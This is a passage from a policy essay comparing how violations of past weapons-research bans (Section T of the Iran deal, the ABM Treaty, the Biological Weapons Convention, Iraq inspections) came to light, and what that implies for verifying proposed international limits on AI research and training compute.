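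Within two years, governments were arguing about whether anyone could verify compliance with Section T. As The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification* explains, the section didn't mention the IAEA or say how to verify compliance, and Russia maintained that the agency had no authority there. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, told Reuters in September 2017 that the agency's "tools are limited". The Tower reports that in the same interview he contrasted Section T with other parts of the deal, which required Iran to make declarations that inspectors could check.

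Albright (2017), in a memo for a think tank critical of the deal, noted that the IAEA's latest quarterly report made at best a general statement about Section T. Albright also noted that Iranian officials had repeatedly said military sites were off limits, and considered visits to those sites essential.

Defenders of the deal thought the inspectors already had enough power. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued that the IAEA could demand access to any site, civilian or military, declared or not, if it needed to check compliance with Section T. That included oil exploration laboratories, which use some of the same explosive systems. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* called the criticisms exaggerated. It argued that the IAEA could demand access wherever it found evidence of cheating, and that Iran had a motive to comply because a refusal could bring back sanctions.

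I find the defenders persuasive on the legal question, but a right to visit any site only helps inspectors who have some idea where to go. When the deal was announced, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, warned that the activities in Section T would be extremely difficult to verify because of their "non-nuclear nature and lack of easy signature to spot", as quoted in the Algemeiner. A team can run a simulation on ordinary computers in any office, so evidence to justify a visit would probably have to come from an informant or an intercepted message.

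Timing would have been a problem too. If Iran objected to a visit, settling the dispute could take up to 24 days under the deal. That is a reasonable limit for detecting uranium enrichment, because traces of uranium can remain in a building for years. But it is far too long for detecting a computer model, which someone could copy to a portable drive and delete from the original machine in minutes.

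The ban was never tested for long. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors the extra access the deal had provided. Axios reported in June 2024 that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining signs that Iranian scientists had done computer modelling relevant to a bomb, though the purpose of the modelling was unclear. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, and that October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it.

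So nobody knows whether inspectors could have enforced Section T. No government publicly proved a breach while all the parties were still in the deal, but this is weak evidence that Iran complied, because there were so few ways to look for one. The modelling reported in 2024 is slightly encouraging because intelligence agencies detected something, although they couldn't tell what it was for.

### How outsiders found out

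The table includes the 1963 test ban for comparison. Its third column covers what foreign inspectors could do and leaves out what intelligence agencies could see from a distance.

| Ban | Physical signature of the forbidden work | Inspectors' access | How violations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Strong: flash, fallout and shock waves | None | Remote sensors could detect forbidden explosions |
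| ABM Treaty | Strong for radars and field tests | None | Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Weak: the buildings also suited vaccine work | None before the 1991 visits | Defectors revealed the extent of the programme |
| Resolution 687 in Iraq | Strong for factories and imports, weak for design work | Very broad, but interrupted from 1998 to 2002 | Documents, interviews, suppliers' records and defectors |
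| Section T in Iran | Weak for computer models, stronger for explosives tests | Disputed | Nobody proved a breach while the deal was intact |

Governments could check two of the bans from a distance, but neither of those covered laboratory work. To check bans that did, they had to rely on people and documents. Access seems to have made a large difference in Iraq, where inspectors pieced together most of the biological programme in about four years. The larger Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years. However, Iraq had also lost a war and was under severe sanctions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection.

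Even with access, inspectors still needed a tip or a document. They walked through al-Hakam in 1991 without being able to prove what it was, and the American and British team had the same problem in the Soviet Union. But they could ask for purchase records, compare people's accounts and come back. This favours the resident inspectors and searches that Scher proposes over occasional visits by satellite analysts or diplomats.

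These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only the programmes that somebody discovered. This can make a source look more reliable than it is. Suppose a country had twenty secret programmes and its enemies exposed five, four of them through defectors. Defectors would account for 80% of the discoveries but would have exposed only 20% of the programmes. Historians can't work out the second figure for real cases, because nobody can count the programmes that stayed secret.

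The known cases were probably also easier to discover than those still unknown. The Soviet programme employed thousands, and the state that protected it collapsed. Iraq lost a war and had to open its files. A small programme in a stable country might produce no senior defector and leave no archive. The known cases show that outsiders often needed insiders to expose banned research, but not that insiders usually do so.

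A ban can work without leading to the discovery of dramatic violations. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and it stayed closed without inspections. Countries that considered a biological programme and decided against it would hardly appear in the record. Research bans may well have reduced the number of people doing the research, even where verification failed to find the worst offender. Scher's main hope for AI is a similar reduction.

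### Where the comparison with AI fails

A weapons programme eventually needs more than knowledge. A physicist with a perfect computer model of a nuclear bomb still has to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large factories and years of work, and a missile designer still has to launch a missile. This is why Section T wasn't the main protection against an Iranian bomb. The deal also limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges, so even if inspectors missed a forbidden simulation, Iran would still have had trouble getting the material for a bomb.

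The MIRI draft has a similar structure, with limits on chips as well as research, but undetected AI research weakens the limit on compute, whereas an undetected nuclear simulation leaves the limit on uranium about as strong as before. Better bomb designs can reduce the amount of uranium needed only down to a minimum set by physics, and nobody has found such a minimum for training compute.

Algorithms are also much easier to copy than weapons. Weapons scientists rely heavily on practical skill, and a recipe for a biological agent may fail for someone who hasn't made it before. But a second team with the complete code for an AI training method can run it on ordinary AI chips and get much the same result. A state could therefore discover a method in one building, use it in another and leave very little at the first for inspectors to find.

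Biological research is the closest of these precedents to AI research, because the same equipment serves legal and illegal purposes. But the Soviet programme needed special buildings to contain dangerous germs, and an accident could kill people nearby, whereas a failed experiment on an AI training method normally produces only a bad model. Scher accepts that AI research looks harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes.

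Some of the differences make verification easier. A large training run is hard to hide, somewhat like a field test, and governments could begin restrictions at that stage, as the ABM Treaty's negotiators did with field testing. The leading AI companies are known, and their employees' work leaves detailed computer records. Most of these employees also live in countries where they can talk to a journalist or change jobs, whereas Pasechnik had to wait for a permitted trip to Paris before he could defect.

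But a limit on large training runs would have to be lowered repeatedly as algorithms improved and smaller runs could produce the same capabilities. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not have this problem, because a national missile defence system still needed large installations throughout the thirty years the treaty lasted.

The delays that governments tolerated with weapons would also do more harm with AI. Inspectors in Iraq had extraordinary powers and still took a little over four years to get the first admission about biological weapons. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, the compute requirement would fall in that time by the whole gap between the MIRI draft's two training thresholds. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years. Even at 1.6-fold a year, the compute requirement would fall nearly 3,000-fold in that time.

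Wrongly concluding that a country is cheating could be just as serious as missing a real violation. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, coalition members would try ordinary pressure such as sanctions before disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. A government might then have to decide whether to attack a data centre based on a defector's story and some unexplained chip purchases. In 2003 the evidence against Iraq looked convincing to people who had seen it cheat before, and Iraq had no good way to prove that it had stopped. Proving this would be even harder for a country accused of secret AI research, because destroying its chips in front of inspectors would not show that its researchers had given up the work.
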